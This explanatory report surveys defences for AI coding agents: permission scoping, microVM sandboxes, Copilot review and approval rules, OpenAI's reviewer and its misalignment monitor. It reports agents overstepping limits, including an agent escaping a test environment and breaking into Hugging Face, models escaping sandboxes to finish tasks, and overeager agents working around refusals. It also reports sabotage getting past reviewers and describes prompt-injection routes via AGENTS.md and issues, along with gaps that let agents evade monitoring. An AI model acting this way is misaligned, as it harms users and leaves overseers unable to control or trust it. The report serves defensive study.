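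Bouras and colleagues planted instructions in five places in each of the five Python projects, including the documentation, a code comment and the test output. The instructions asked for plausible actions, such as running one of the project's own utilities. Four agents shared each job: a coordinator, one to run the tests, one to edit and one to verify the repair. The researchers ran each combination of project and location three times under each of four sets of permissions, for 300 runs in total, all with Qwen3.5-Flash.

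| Permissions | Injected action ran | Repairs completed | Mean time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One list per job, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list, which forbade well-known dangerous actions such as reading password files, made almost no difference because the injected actions looked like ordinary work. A list tailored to the job helped somewhat. Most of the improvement came with CapScope, which also divided the permissions among the agents.

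CapScope didn't make the model any less likely to follow injected instructions. The agents still attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the harness blocked it in all but three of those. This is useful to a designer because the protection doesn't depend on how well the model resists. But if a model followed planted text as rarely as the ones in the Trajectory Labs test, CapScope would have far fewer attacks to stop and would still have the same drawbacks.

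All three successful attacks came through AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that many coding agents load automatically. An attack can succeed if an agent receives a broader permission than its task needs. Planted text can also influence how the coordinator describes a task, and therefore which permissions it requests for the next agent. Those permissions must still be on the job's original list, but some permissions on that list are enough to do harm.

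CapScope made legitimate repairs somewhat more likely to fail, but its larger effect was to slow them down. Seven repairs failed with CapScope, compared with three when the agents had no restrictions. In two of the seven, the original list didn't include permission to edit the file with the bug. In two more, the agent running the tests worked out the correct edit but wasn't allowed to make it, and the job never reached the agent that could. The last three passed their tests but exceeded the 15-minute limit. A user could have rescued the first two by approving the missing permission, but the researchers had switched approvals off.

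With CapScope, the mean time rose from 145 to 316 seconds. A few very slow runs account for much of the increase, and the median with CapScope was 208 seconds. Agents often retried after a refusal, as they did in 27 of the 34 runs where they attempted the injected action. Every run contained planted instructions, so the figures don't show how much CapScope would slow an ordinary job. In a larger project, it would be harder to predict which files a job needs, and agents would probably be wrongly refused more often.

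CapScope also needs a sandbox underneath it. An agent with permission to run the tests will run whatever code the tests contain, and CapScope doesn't control what that code does. It doesn't keep files confidential either, because some permitted commands can read files outside the folders the agent is supposed to see.

Other researchers have developed the idea further. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes PORTICO, a system that withdraws a permission when the reason for it ends. For example, an agent changing a timeout setting might briefly need to edit a second part of the code. It would lose that access afterwards, so planted text it read later couldn't make it misuse the access. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), as in CapScope, an agent can pass on only part of its authority. Agents can exchange messages freely, but messages never grant permissions, so a hijacked agent can't gain access by asking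 another agent for it.

CapScope would not have stopped RoguePilot automatically. It drafts its list from the user's request, which it treats as trusted, and in Codespaces the attacker's issue replaced that request. GitHub would first have to ask the developer what the agent should do, and treat the issue only as material for the agent to read. The developer would have to type just a sentence, but if that sentence is only "fix this issue", CapScope has little besides the file names to use when it decides what the agents may touch.

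## SideKernel: a virtual machine that treats the agent as the attacker

CapScope limits which actions an agent may take, but it needs a sandbox to contain the code those actions run. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a sandbox for Macs that treats the agent as an attacker with full control of everything inside it. Prasakis says planted instructions or a dangerous hallucination could turn an agent hostile, but calls the reason "immaterial" because the sandbox has to hold either way. The same assumption covers a model that meant harm from the start, so SideKernel applies the control stance to a tool for ordinary developers.

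### A computer inside the computer

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every other program's access to files, memory and the network. In a process-level sandbox like Codex's, the agent's commands share a kernel with the developer's other programs, and that kernel also enforces the sandbox's restrictions. Hostile code that exploits a flaw in the kernel could therefore take over the whole machine.

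A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel. An agent that takes complete control of this kernel still controls only the simulated computer. To reach the real one, it would also have to exploit a flaw in the virtual machine monitor, the program that runs the simulation. SideKernel uses a microVM, which leaves out most features of a full virtual machine, so an attacker has fewer features to exploit. Amazon runs its cloud customers' code in microVMs for the same reason.

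Because the virtual machine has a separate kernel, the developer can also give the agent administrator rights inside it, so the agent can install system software without asking anyone.

A microVM isolates code better than a container does, but Prasakis leaves open how it compares with Seatbelt, the process-level macOS sandbox that Claude Code uses on Macs, because the answer depends on the threat model. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a researcher who found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine did not contain an agent skilled at hacking. The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker, the microVM software that Amazon uses. SideKernel relies on Apple's virtualization software and Prasakis's own code, which has not had a formal security review.

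### The host and the network

Prasakis describes two boundaries around the sandbox. The "south boundary" separates it from the developer's Mac and protects the Mac's programs and every file outside the project. The "north boundary" separates it from the internet and other machines, and controls there should stop the agent from sending out the project's data or attacking other people's computers. Prasakis cites the July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

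SideKernel protects the Mac fairly thoroughly. When the developer types `sidekernel` in a project folder, it starts a new microVM that can access only that folder. The agent can request other files, and the developer approves or refuses the request in a window on the Mac, outside the sandbox. The main accepted risk is that the agent can read, change or destroy anything in the project folder. SideKernel also automatically makes any network service the agent starts available on the Mac. This saves the developer some setup, but Prasakis notes that a malicious agent could use it to offer a malicious service.

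The network protection is much cruder, with only a single switch. When on, it blocks every outgoing connection except those to Anthropic's servers, which Claude Code needs to work. Turning it off requires the user's approval and allows all outgoing connections. If the tests for auth.ts need a package from a public registry, the developer can't allow access to just that registry.

Prasakis had planned finer network rules and a log of the sites the agent contacts, but cut them to finish the project within a Georgia Tech course. Prasakis also deliberately relaxed the usual deny-by-default rule where it would get in users' way. The imbalance therefore reflects limited time and a preference for convenience rather than a view that stolen data matters less than a damaged Mac.

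Even with the switch on, data could leak through the one remaining connection. The leak described earlier, in Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, Cowork, went through an approved domain that belonged to Anthropic itself. Anthropic fixed it with a filter that accepts only requests carrying the session's own credentials. Prasakis presents SideKernel's proxy for Anthropic requests as a way to hide the user's login and doesn't mention such a filter.

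### Convenience tests without security tests

Prasakis began with a survey of 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents. Only 26 of the 68 ran their agents in an isolated environment, while 35 had never done so and seven had stopped. Six of those seven said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort. A third of the agent users worked in security, so Prasakis expects isolation to be less common among developers in general. But seven of the people who had never used an isolated environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was enough, so some of those counted as never having used isolation probably used process-level sandboxes.

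Of the 33 current and former users, eight complained about having to set up their tools and logins again, eight about networking and seven about sharing files. Only four said the sandbox was slow. Prasakis turned the three most common complaints into 23 yes-or-no tests and compared SideKernel with four other microVM sandboxes that run on Macs.

| Tests | SideKernel | Docker Sandboxes | Microsandbox, Shuru and SmolVM (each) |
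| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sharing files and the clipboard | 8 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| Networking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Setup, saved changes and logins | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Total | 19 of 23 | 19 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

A sandbox passes a test if it has a documented feature for the task, even if that feature is awkward to use. Prasakis wrote SideKernel, chose the tests and judged the results, and acknowledges that this could introduce bias.

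SideKernel ties with Docker, but its failures matter more for security. Neither tells programs inside the sandbox when somebody edits a file on the Mac, which could disrupt tools that reload a project after each change. Docker's other three failures involve conveniences, two with the clipboard and one with a shared login. SideKernel's other three involve a list of allowed sites, a log of sites contacted and a safe place for the developer's own keys, all of which a designer who expected a hostile agent would want. Docker's documentation now describes both clipboard features, so a new comparison might put Docker ahead.

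The score doesn't reflect all of SideKernel's compatibility limits. SideKernel supports only Claude Code, and Prasakis tested it on two kinds of Apple processor and one version of macOS. Because the virtual machine runs Linux, an agent inside it can't test native Mac applications. This may not matter to someone building a website, but someone developing Mac applications would need another sandbox.

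Prasakis reports no startup times, runtime overhead or attempts to break out of the virtual machine, so the security case rests on the architecture alone. Docker sells a similar product, and its *Why MicroVMs* (2026) says the sandboxes start fast enough that "there is no tradeoff", but gives no figures. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* says the overhead of virtualization is often modest compared with that of calling a language model. That seems plausible for a long session, but NVIDIA gives no measurements either.

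Cowork is better evidence of a virtual machine's practical drawbacks, because Anthropic had to redesign the product after building it. In the first version, the whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic moved the agent out of the virtual machine and kept only the code the agent runs inside it. It also moved out local tools that connect to the agent through MCP, a standard for linking models to other software, because updates to the virtual machine kept breaking them. Those tools now run on the user's computer like any other installed program.

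Isolating a hostile agent can also make it harder to supervise. Companies using Cowork found that the security software monitoring their employees' computers couldn't see inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't live monitoring.

### What practitioners recommend

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's systems by attacking them, requires three controls that block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the project, and changes to configuration files anywhere. It only recommends virtualization. These priorities make sense for a developer with limited patience, since a process-level sandbox can enforce all three required controls with less overhead than a virtual machine.

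NVIDIA says the agent must not change configuration files, even with the user's approval, because some of them contain commands that start automatically, often outside the sandbox. Developers have to make those edits by hand. SideKernel breaks this rule because its agent can change anything in the project folder.

NVIDIA also recommends requiring a fresh approval every time an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, because an approval given for a legitimate action could later permit an attack. Developers would have to answer each prompt instead of clicking "don't ask again." This can work only if the sandbox's ordinary permissions cover nearly everything the agent needs to do, and NVIDIA does intend approvals to be an infrequent fallback.

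Other organizations recommend sandboxes without agreeing on a particular kind. Thoughtworks' *Sandboxed execution for coding agents* (2026) calls them "a sensible default". The University of Cambridge's *Isolating agentic AI coding tools with Docker Sandboxes* describes a trial in one of the university's computing divisions and says the approach isn't yet an agreed standard there.

Docker's sandbox installs with one command and works with most major coding agents on macOS, Windows and Linux. Each sandbox has its own copy of Docker's software for building and running containers, which many projects need for their tests. Docker blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them, but warns that some of its default rules are broad. One allows connections to all of Google's programming services, so a careful developer has to read the list and remove what the job doesn't need.

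The developer also has to decide how the agent gets the project. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes three options:

- With a direct mount, the usual choice, the agent edits the developer's real files. This needs no extra steps, but an accidental deletion is just as real.
- In clone mode, the agent can only read the original and makes its changes in a private copy. The developer then has to fetch the changes and merge them. The agent can still read everything in the repository folder, including passwords that the developer told Git to ignore.
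- A sandbox with no mount starts empty, which suits experiments but leaves the developer to bring in any code the agent needs.

Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, proposes a different division, in which the agent runs on the developer's machine as usual but sends every command to a separate Linux sandbox. The sandbox can access only the folders the developer chooses and has no network access by default. Willison wanted to try small, cheap models, including ones that run on a laptop, which make more mistakes and are more likely to follow planted instructions. A sandbox protects the user whether the model is weak or strong, whereas auto mode and Auto-review come only with particular products.

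Keeping the agent outside the sandbox prevents it from altering its own surroundings from within. The sandbox also needs no connection to the company that runs the model, so the developer can cut off its network completely and the agent will still work, which isn't possible with SideKernel. However, the harness has to send every action to the sandbox. Willison's example ensures this by turning off the agent's built-in tools, and if a developer forgot that step, the agent could bypass the sandbox.

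The simplest of Willison's three prototypes takes two commands to start. It runs on v86, a simulated processor that needs no special installation. *v86 Sandbox Evaluation* puts v86 on a level with a 32-bit Pentium 4, a chip from the early 2000s. It can run Python and Git, but not software that requires a 64-bit system. The other two prototypes use Apple's container software and QEMU, an established program for running virtual machines. Claude Code and Codex need somewhat more setup than the small agent in the example.

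O'Shei (2026), in *External sandboxes split agent reasoning from execution*, raises the more general problem that many projects depend on a local database or a company's internal services. If the sandbox can't reach them, the tests fail, and developers may keep adding exceptions to the network rules until little isolation remains. They could copy the database into the sandbox, but then they have to keep the copy up to date. O'Shei's worry is realistic, since networking was among the most common complaints in Prasakis's survey.

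### Keys that the agent can use but not see

All of these designs try to keep secrets out of the agent's environment. The usual method is a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that handles the agent's outgoing requests. The agent sends a request without a working key, and the proxy adds the real one. Willison describes a version by the software company Deno in which code in the sandbox gets only a placeholder. The proxy replaces it with the real key only in requests to the site that the developer has paired with that key.

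SideKernel keeps the Claude login outside the agent's environment, in the Mac's password system. Docker does the same with keys to AI services and also lets developers store their own. OpenAI likewise advises its customers to route requests through a service that adds credentials outside the agent's environment. NVIDIA recommends starting with no secrets and adding only those the current task needs, ideally as short-lived tokens.

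This requires some setup for each service, and tools that expect to find a password in a file may need changes. Willison built an easier but weaker alternative, a small web page where the developer can enter keys on a remote machine without pasting them into the chat. It offers no protection from a hostile agent, because the agent can fetch the keys with a command.

### When the reason matters again

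Prasakis is largely right that the agent's motive does not matter for containment. In the September accident, a virtual machine that could write only to the project copy should have kept the script away from the live files, whether the agent had made a mistake, followed a stranger's instructions or intended the damage. Anthropic makes the same argument about secrets, since nobody can steal them from a sandbox that never contained them.

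The agent's likely motive does affect how strong the isolation needs to be. A process-level sandbox would stop a script that deletes the wrong folder just as well as a virtual machine would, and with less trouble, because the script doesn't exploit flaws in the kernel. The second kernel is worth the extra trouble when the agent may try to escape. This can happen even when the agent means no harm, since Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox simply to finish a task.

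Containment also doesn't check the code that the developer deliberately takes out of the sandbox. A coding agent is useful because its code gets used elsewhere. An agent's honest mistakes are unplanned, and many will break a test. A hijacked agent can add the forged key from Bouras and colleagues' example. A subversive one could choose a flaw that it expects the tests and the reviewer to miss. SideKernel passes all three kinds of change to the real project folder in the same way.

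Some of those files can also run before anyone has read them, because Git, build tools and code editors run certain project files automatically when the developer commits, builds or opens the folder. Docker therefore tells users to treat files changed during a direct-mount session like a contribution from an untrusted stranger. It also warns that an ordinary diff omits Git hooks, the scripts that Git runs automatically. Clone mode keeps the agent from altering those hooks, but the developer still has to review the code before merging it.

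The same problem arises between sessions. SideKernel has a `save` command that keeps installed packages and settings for later sandboxes, because users disliked setting everything up again. A developer will probably notice if the agent has accidentally broken something and start afresh, but `save` also preserves anything the agent has planted deliberately. NVIDIA recommends rebuilding long-lived sandboxes regularly, perhaps once a week, which means repeating some of the setup that `save` avoids. Docker's sandboxes can share a folder of reusable instructions for agents, and Docker warns that an agent with write access to this folder can influence agents in other sandboxes.

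A proxy prevents an agent from stealing credentials but not from misusing them. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, distinguishes whether an agent can reach a service from what it may do there. In its example, an agent was limited in which part of a gym's booking system it could call, but not in whose reservation it could change. Docker by default also lets programs in the sandbox use the developer's SSH keys, which are used to log in to servers and sign code. The keys stay on the host, but any program in the sandbox can request a login or a signature.

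The PocketOS case shows how much a proxy's protection depends on what the key permits. With a proxy, the deletion would have failed if nobody had set up a Railway key for the agent's job, because the proxy would have had no key to add. But if the developer had given the proxy the same all-powerful token for some legitimate purpose, the proxy would have added it to the deletion request too. Removing the few permissions that could cause a disaster may be enough to protect against accidents, but an adversary would search the remaining permissions for the most harmful request that still seemed routine.

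NVIDIA's guidance does not cover inaccurate or manipulated output. NVIDIA makes that the user's responsibility, and users may not be ready for it. A developer writing on Docker's website describes letting Claude Code rework hundreds of files and checking only whether the site still worked. The developer admits "I would not have noticed" if the agent had altered a script that Git runs automatically.

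## GitHub's cloud agent: reviewing code whose author may be hostile

Somebody still has to check a coding agent's code after it leaves the sandbox. On GitHub, developers usually propose a change through a pull request, a page that shows the edited lines so that other people can review them before somebody merges them into the shared code. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which the company called the Copilot coding agent until spring 2026, takes on a task, edits the code on a remote machine and opens a pull request.

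### From a task to a merge

According to GitHub's *Application card*, the cloud agent responds only to people with permission to change the repository. The agent also filters out hidden characters that could conceal instructions in an issue, but an outsider can still write visible instructions there.

The agent works in a temporary environment, either a lightweight cloud sandbox or a machine on GitHub Actions, the service that many projects use to test and release their software. On GitHub's own Actions machines, each session gets a fresh virtual machine. The agent receives only the secrets that administrators have set aside for it, and cannot read the ones that the project's other automation uses.

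The agent can push to only one branch, normally a new one whose name starts with `copilot/`. Since 24 March 2026, a developer can also mention @copilot in an existing pull request to have the agent change it directly, according to GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (2026). In both cases, the agent cannot push to the default branch, which holds the shared code, and it cannot merge.

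A firewall limits which sites the agent's commands can reach. By default, it allows the common public package registries. When it blocks a request, the pull request shows the address and the command that tried to reach it, so the reviewer sees the attempt while deciding whether to accept the code. GitHub warns that the firewall is not a comprehensive security solution. It doesn't cover the project's setup steps or outside tools connected through MCP, and a sophisticated attack may get past it. It also works only in the GitHub Actions environment, so a team that chooses the cloud sandbox shouldn't assume that the firewall protects it.

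Before the agent finishes, it scans its code for known kinds of vulnerability, exposed secrets and unsafe dependencies. It also has Copilot code review, GitHub's AI reviewer, check the code. According to GitHub, repository administrators can turn these checks off to make the agent faster.

Opening a pull request often starts workflows, which are automated jobs that test the code or prepare a release. Workflows may have access to the project's secrets, and the pull request may have changed the code they run. When Copilot opens a pull request, its workflows therefore wait until someone with write access approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) compares this to how open-source projects treat outside contributors. The wait slows testing, so repository administrators can now turn it off, although GitHub warns that unreviewed code could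 then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets. The agent can already run the tests in its own environment, so keeping the wait may delay a team less than it expects.

Many repositories also require an approval before anyone can merge. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, approval from the developer who gave Copilot the task won't count, so another reviewer must approve. GitHub had the same rule while the agent was in public preview. The rule doesn't protect repositories that don't require approvals, where one developer can presumably assign the task and merge the result alone.

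GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (1 September 2026) announced a public preview in which administrators can let the AI reviewer submit an approval that counts towards the required number. Any new commit cancels the approval, as it would cancel a person's.

| Rule | Default | Who can change it | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent pushes to one branch and cannot merge | On | GitHub documents no off switch | Existing pull requests included since 24 March 2026 |
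| The firewall limits the agent's commands | On | Repository administrators, unless their organization has locked the setting | Off switch on the settings page since 16 July 2025, organization control since 3 April 2026 |
| Security scans and an AI review check the agent's code | On | Repository administrators | In the current documentation |
| Workflows wait for a person | On | Repository administrators | Off switch since 13 March 2026 |
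| The developer who assigned the task cannot supply a required approval | On where the repository requires approvals | Whoever sets the repository's approval rules | In force during the public preview |
| Copilot's own approval counts | Off | Administrators of the enterprise, organization or repository | Since 1 September 2026 |

GitHub (2025) announced the firewall's off switch, and GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced the organization-wide control. Unless an organization uses that control, each repository still has its own firewall setting. Most of the protections therefore depend on one administrator having the patience to leave them on.

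### Why authors don't approve their own work

Banks and accounting departments have long had one employee prepare a payment and another release it. *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben* (Cornelißen, 2026) discusses Copilot's approvals in terms of this "four-eyes principle". A second person helps against carelessness because people rereading their own work tend to see what they meant to write. It also helps against dishonesty because a dishonest employee has to fool a colleague or recruit one. The company doesn't need to know which kind of employee it has, but it has to pay for a second person's time on every change.

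GitHub in effect treats the developer who assigned the task as an author, even though Copilot wrote the code. Otherwise, an employee who wanted to avoid scrutiny could have the agent write a change and then personally approve it, and anyone reading the records would think a reviewer had checked somebody else's work.

A second reader helps most when the two readers miss different mistakes. Suppose an author makes 100 mistakes and finds 70 of them on rereading. A reviewer who also finds 70% of mistakes would reduce the remaining 30 to nine if the two people's blind spots are unrelated, but would find none of the 30 if their blind spots are identical.

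### One model as author and reviewer

Constantin (2026) reports in *GitHub Universe* that agents now start 40% of pull requests. GitHub counted 17.9 billion pushes of code this year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A widely used model can repeat the same flaw in thousands of unrelated projects, whereas a programmer with a bad habit damages only the projects they work on.

The agent has signed its commits since April, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). Each commit also names the developer who started the task and links to the session log. Signing doesn't improve the code, but a company that lost confidence in the agent could use these records to find the agent's changes and clean them up.

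AI reviewers are an obvious way to keep up with the volume. On 27 August, GitHub (2026) began giving full AI reviews to the cloud agent's pull requests in repositories that request reviews automatically, and removed the limit of 300 files or 20,000 lines. The approval feature followed five days later, and its announcement doesn't exclude pull requests from GitHub's own cloud agent. If GitHub allows such approvals, a repository that requires one approval could merge a change that Copilot both wrote and approved. The developer who assigned the task might read the change, but nobody else would have to. That would be odd, because the same developer's approval would not have counted.

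A team could require two approvals, so that at least one still comes from a person. It could also use the path limits to let Copilot approve changes to a help page but not to auth.ts. A hostile author cannot get around a path limit by persuading Copilot, but some harmless-looking text files also contain instructions for agents, and all three successful attacks on CapScope came through such a file. GitHub recommends that teams protect Copilot's configuration files by naming people who must approve every change to them. Cornelißen thinks the approval feature is better built than the headline suggests, but advises developers to talk to someone outside their team before turning it on.

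GitHub's guidance is also more cautious than its new feature. The *Application card* tells customers to use Copilot code review to supplement human review, not replace it.

Using several models could reduce the problem of shared blind spots. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) reports that a default-level review now uses three reviewer models and another model to combine their findings. The most thorough level uses eight agents (Pogorelec, *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*, 2026). Extra reviewers add much less if they share a model or have similar training. Customers can't choose which models review their code, so they can't ensure that the reviewer comes from a different company than the model that wrote the code.

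The reviews are cheap compared with a programmer's time. GitHub estimates that a review typically costs $0.05 to $1 at the lightest level and $0.25 to $5 at the default level, plus computing time on GitHub Actions.

A human reviewer may not catch sabotage either. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How well can developers detect sabotage from an AI coding agent?* reports on a 2026 Northeastern University study of 107 developers. In 83 of the study's 88 sessions without an automated monitor, the coding agent's sabotage ended up in the committed code.

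### OpenAI's automated reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues' December 2025 post, which argued for checking code without trusting its author, describes how OpenAI trained a reviewer for Codex. Most earlier AI reviewers saw only the diff (the lines a change adds and removes) and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fast, but the reviewer can't tell whether a function elsewhere depends on a removed line.

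When OpenAI gave GPT-5 the whole repository and the ability to run code, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further. Human graders judged the models' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They found that GPT-5 with only the diff made many valuable comments but also many wrong ones, while the specially trained model's comments were less likely to be wrong or unimportant.

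The team then chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy tool. They express the value of a comment as

*P*(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose fixing a bug now saves an hour of work later, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten minutes through distraction and lost trust. The reviewer should then comment only if it is at least 21% sure. Pointing out a typo in a private notebook could waste more time than it saves, even when the comment is correct.

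By October 2025, Codex's reviewer was handling over 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. Developers seem to find its comments useful. When it comments on a change, the author edits the code in about 53% of cases, and more than 80% of reactions to comments are positive. But these rates cover only the comments it made, so they don't measure how many bugs it missed.

Codex used the same underlying model to write code and to review it, so OpenAI compared the reviewer's performance on code written by people and by Codex. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex's cloud agent. Authors changed the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% for human-written pull requests. OpenAI concludes that the reviewer is similarly effective on both, but acknowledges that the measure is indirect. Some of the gap may reflect different kinds of work.

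OpenAI also tested how many known bugs the reviewer found with different amounts of compute. It found a large share of the serious ones even with a small fraction of the compute used to write the code, which makes sense because a reviewer needs to find only one flaw. But when the researchers reduced the reviewer's compute, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. That could be because the reviewer shares blind spots with the model that wrote the code, or because model-written bugs are harder to find.

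### Flaws planted on purpose

OpenAI's test of known bugs used problems that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed. That works for ordinary mistakes, but it is a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches flaws designed to escape review, because any that the earlier reviewer missed would not be in the test set. A better test would plant flaws in real changes and count how many the reviewer finds, preferably with a model writing the flaws to evade detection.

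Preferring few false alarms also makes more sense when flaws are accidental than when they are deliberate. If catching a flaw saved 10,000 minutes of work after a break-in, rather than the hour in the earlier example, the same formula would justify a comment when the reviewer was only 0.15% sure. A reviewer that followed this rule would raise hundreds of false alarms for every real flaw, and developers would soon ignore it. The formula also doesn't account for an author who can choose flaws that fall just below the threshold.

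A team could run two reviewers with different settings. The usual one would make a few reliable comments on every change. The other would have a much lower threshold for flagging problems, but would examine only sensitive code, such as logins, payments and release scripts, and send its findings to a security specialist. OpenAI already uses a related division in training, where automated checks can be oversensitive because no developer has to read the false alarms. Here the specialist would have to read them, which is practical only if the list of sensitive files stays short.

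In November, GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) introduced an optional setting called Adaptive, which gives routine pull requests a quick review and risky ones a deeper review. This is a sensible way to save money when the concern is accidental mistakes, but a hostile author has an incentive to make a dangerous change look routine. A team could instead keep a fixed, thorough level of review for repositories that handle logins or payments.

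The forged signing key from Bouras and colleagues' example would test all of these measures. The agent's branch limit and firewall wouldn't prevent the edit, and a scan for known vulnerabilities would probably not flag the swapped key. A reviewer with access to the whole repository could look for other evidence that the key had changed, but if it ran the tampered test, it would see the same official-looking notice that fooled the author. Running code therefore exposes the reviewer to some of the same attacks, and because that code may be hostile, the reviewer needs its own sandbox. Copilot's reviewer has used a wider range of command-line tools since September, according to GitHub's *Auto-resolution and analysis updates in Copilot code review* (2026), and administrators can set separate firewall rules for it.

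To catch the key, somebody would have to compare it with a record the agent couldn't edit, such as a list kept by the company's security team. This takes a few minutes, and changes to signing keys should be rare enough that the delay hardly matters.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. GitHub's Agent Merge feature now has Copilot watch a pull request and fix whatever blocks it, such as failing workflows. This saves developers tedious work but makes passing tests weaker evidence of the author's intentions, because an agent keeps working until the tests pass.

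### Hazard analysis inside AI companies

AI companies have the most to lose from a flaw in agent-written code, because their agents can work on the systems that train and test future models. In 2026, researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, an AI risk organization, studied how these companies oversee their coding agents. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* summarizes their analysis.

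The researchers applied three hazard-analysis methods that industries such as aviation, nuclear power and chemicals have used for decades. They built a model of a typical AI developer from public information about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then looked for failures that could arise from interactions among its people, software and policies, which can happen even if every part does its job. One method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), traces how small, ordinary variations in people's work can combine into an accident.

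The researchers found no one named in public documents as responsible for several important jobs, including pausing or restricting a model and keeping access rules current. One company role can approve a temporary deployment before an audit is complete, but no public document names who would withdraw it. Each company may well have assigned these jobs internally, but outsiders can't check.

Timing is another weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI monitor their internal coding agents after the session ends, so a warning can arrive when somebody has already merged the code. At Anthropic, people review only about thirty summaries a week. A new model can also start work before anyone has updated the monitor's rules for it.

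The analysis also criticizes the usual practice of submitting an agent's code with the agent's own explanation of what it did and why, because reviewers tend to accept that explanation. GitHub's cloud agent likewise writes a description of its changes, and Copilot code review receives the pull request's title and description along with the code. Anthropic, by contrast, withheld the agent's explanations from Claude Code's action reviewer. Code reviewers need to know what a change is for, but they could learn that from the developer's original request and read the agent's explanation only after forming their own view.

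Over months, agent-written code and tests become the standard reviewers use to judge what looks normal. If the agent has a consistent blind spot, its tests will probably have it too. Meanwhile, companies add exceptions to permissions, drop monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged as the number of pull requests grows. Each decision, like switching off the wait for workflows, can be reasonable by itself, but they all reduce the margin of safety.

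The researchers' main recommendation is that companies publish combined or redacted indicators in their safety reports and give the full operational data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute. The auditor could then notice gradual changes without the details of a company's defences becoming public. This would require more record-keeping, and the auditor would need enough expertise to interpret the data.

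Because the analysis relies on public descriptions of how oversight should work, it may miss unpublished safeguards and failures to follow the published ones. FRAM also assumes that variations come from people doing their best under pressure. The researchers acknowledge that this assumption fails if an agent is gaming its controls, so their findings apply better to accidents and gradual neglect than to deliberate subversion.

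A company that uses Copilot could track some of the same changes on a smaller scale. It could count the repositories where administrators have turned off the firewall or the requirement that workflows wait for approval, and the merged pull requests that nobody except the person who assigned the task had read.

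## OpenAI: monitoring its own coding agents for misalignment

OpenAI's employees use coding agents on the company's own systems, where an agent can sometimes read the code behind a safeguard and try to change it. In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that searches records of these agents' sessions for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with company rules. Unlike code review, the monitor examines how an agent did its work rather than the result. It has covered tens of millions of sessions, so it also provides some evidence on whether coding agents deliberately work against their users.

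### What the monitor reads

Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking that reviews each session after it ends. It reads the messages, the tool calls and their output, and the agent's chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it replies or acts. If something looks wrong, the monitor assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff, who investigate.

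Reviewers that check an agent's actions get less information than OpenAI's monitor. Claude Code's reviewer gets none of the agent's explanations, and Codex's Auto-review does not get the hidden reasoning. OpenAI's monitor needs the reasoning because it is meant to detect intent. The same deletion can be a mistake or sabotage, and the agent's reasoning may be the only evidence of which it was. However, a model that could control its reasoning could make it look innocent.

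The monitor finishes reviewing a session within 30 minutes of its end. That is often soon enough to cancel a leaked key or reverse a bad change before anyone builds on it, but it would have been too late for PocketOS, which lost its database in nine seconds.

OpenAI said its monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, with the rest mostly in custom or local setups. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that METR, a research group that assesses risks from advanced AI, estimated that only about 75% to 94% of internal traffic from agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model qualified for monitoring. Both figures may be right, because METR published its estimate seven months later and counted only traffic from the stronger models. But a designer taking the control stance would most want to watch those models.

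A hostile model that could tell which sessions were unmonitored could misbehave only in those. In its exercise, METR also found ways agents could, in principle, have escaped monitoring or exceeded their restrictions. OpenAI says it has since patched the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

### Five months without a top-level alert

In its first five months, the monitor reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them from OpenAI's tests of the system. No real session triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

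Most of what OpenAI learned concerned overeager agents, which were too willing to work around restrictions to reach a user's goal, especially when the wording of the request encouraged it. In one case, an agent that met a refusal tried several ways around it before switching to an approach that respected the limits. OpenAI concluded that its standing instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them. Similar incidents then became less frequent but did not stop. This fits overeagerness, since a change of wording would probably have less effect on a model with a hidden aim.

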